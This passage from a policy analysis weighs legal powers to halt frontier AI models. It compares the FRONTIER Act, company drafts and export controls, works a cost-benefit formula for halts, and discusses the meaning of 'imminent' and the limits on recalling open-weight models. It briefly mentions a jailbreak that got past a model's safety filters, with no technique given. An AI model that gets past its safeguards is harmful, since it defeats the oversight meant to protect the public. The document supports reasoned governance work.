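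Of the four, only the FRONTIER Act provides a lawful way to stop the model the same day over the company's objection. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the assessor refers the risk, whether the Secretary agrees that it is "imminent", and whether he thinks there is time to give the company notice first. He could also do nothing. He would answer to a president who in September called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

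Voluntary review looks like the weakest scheme in the table, since officials would learn of the finding only if they had done the test themselves or someone told them. But the government could still use export controls, as it did in June, and the model might then be unavailable by day 1. It could do the same under OpenAI's blueprint, which does not limit the powers of other agencies. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this, while Anthropic's draft may not. If a law includes no formal power to halt a model, the government may therefore still halt one, but without rules for doing so.

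### What a mistaken halt costs

A regulator can make two mistakes, stopping a safe model or leaving a dangerous one available. Making one less likely usually makes the other more likely. In simple terms, a halt is worth ordering when

*probability that the halt averts the harm × size of the harm > cost of the halt*

If a hypothetical model earns $13 billion a year, halting it for 14 days forgoes about $0.5 billion in revenue. Dividing that cost by the size of the harm the halt would prevent gives the probability of harm at which the halt breaks even.

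| Harm averted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | 5% |
| $100 billion | 0.5% |
| $1 trillion | 0.05% |

The state laws and both federal bills set their damage threshold at $1 billion. An official who halted this model to prevent a harm of that size would need to believe the halt had at least a 50% chance of working. For a $100 billion harm, a 0.5% chance would be enough.

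Lost revenue is only a rough measure of what a halt costs. Customers usually value a product at more than they pay for it, and they may have to rebuild their software or miss deadlines. Security staff lose a tool for finding flaws before attackers do, which was a serious complaint in June. The company may lose customers permanently, and other developers may hesitate to invest if they think the government will treat them the same way. But the company saves computing costs while the model is off, and many customers will manage with an older model. The total could be several times the lost revenue or well below it.

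Deaths also need a dollar value if they are to be weighed against lost revenue. At an assumed $10 million each, 50 deaths come to $0.5 billion, the same as the revenue lost in the example. On those numbers, halting this model to prevent a harm at the casualty threshold would make sense only if the official were practically certain that the harm would otherwise occur. Few people would reason this way about a known victim, and a smaller model would cost much less to halt. Still, the calculation suggests that the official should worry far more about the possible deaths of thousands than about whether a case just clears the threshold.

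The probability in the formula is the chance that the halt prevents the harm. This can be much lower than the chance that the harm occurs, because attackers will switch to another model if it gives them the same help. Any judgment of the June order therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's retests. If they are right, stopping Fable prevented almost nothing, however bad the possible cyberattacks were. If the jailbreak gave access to abilities that only Mythos had, the order might easily have done more good than harm.

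### What "imminent" should mean

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both use the word "imminent" to limit the power to halt. The formula gives that limit some support, but for a narrower reason than the bills' wording suggests.

If the 1% risk in the pathogen finding is spread evenly over the year, the chance of an attack in any given fortnight is about 0.04%. At $10 million a life, the 10,000 deaths come to $100 billion. If the company can repair the filters in 14 days while the model stays on sale, halting the model for that time would avert about $38 million in expected harm but cost $0.5 billion, so ordering the repair without a halt is clearly better.

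Now suppose the company refuses to repair the filters. If a halt makes the company repair them, the halt averts nearly the whole year's risk, an expected harm of about $1 billion. That is twice what the halt costs, even though an attack is no more imminent than before.

The risk will be uneven. If the jailbreak prompt spread online and the chance of an attack in the next fortnight rose to 1%, the model should be taken offline at once, even if the company was already working on a fix. A jailbreak that only a specialist could find might leave more time.

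Officials should be able to halt a model when it could cause grave harm before the developer can fix it, or when the developer refuses to fix it within a reasonable time. A rule limited to imminent harm would cover only the first case. Representative Trahan's November outline includes a power to order corrections, which would help with the second, particularly if officials could suspend a model whose developer ignored the order. EU law already allows something similar.

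None of this would let officials calculate the right answer, because nobody can reliably tell a 0.05% risk from a 0.5% one, and that tenfold difference can reverse the result. A statute could still require the decision-maker to accept a lower probability of harm as grounds for a halt when the possible harm is greater, and to explain in writing why a repair or a partial restriction would not be enough. A judge could review whether the decision-maker had done both without knowing the exact risk.

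### When nobody can recall the model

All these powers depend on the developer being able to switch the model off, which it can't do once it has published the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy, as Rozenshtein explains. An order can still stop the developer from running its own service and releasing future versions of the model, and perhaps lead large cloud companies to stop offering the model.

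The legal tool that officials used in June may fail at the same moment. Harvard Law Review points to an exception in the export rules for software that its maker has widely disseminated. The exception gave Anthropic a plausible defence even though it had kept Fable on its own servers. A developer that had put its weights on a public website would have a much stronger one. Chinese companies already publish models that Axios describes as rivals to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and those models are well beyond the reach of a Commerce Department order or a judge in Washington.

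The decision whether to halt an openly released model has to come before publication, because a mistaken release is permanent. A mistaken delay of two weeks costs the developer fairly little, since it often earns little from the model directly, though researchers and small companies waiting for the model would lose out. If Congress keeps the word "imminent", it should specify that the word can cover the last chance to prevent a harm as well as the harm itself. Otherwise a court could find that an attack was still years away and let the developer publish, after which no order could halt the model.
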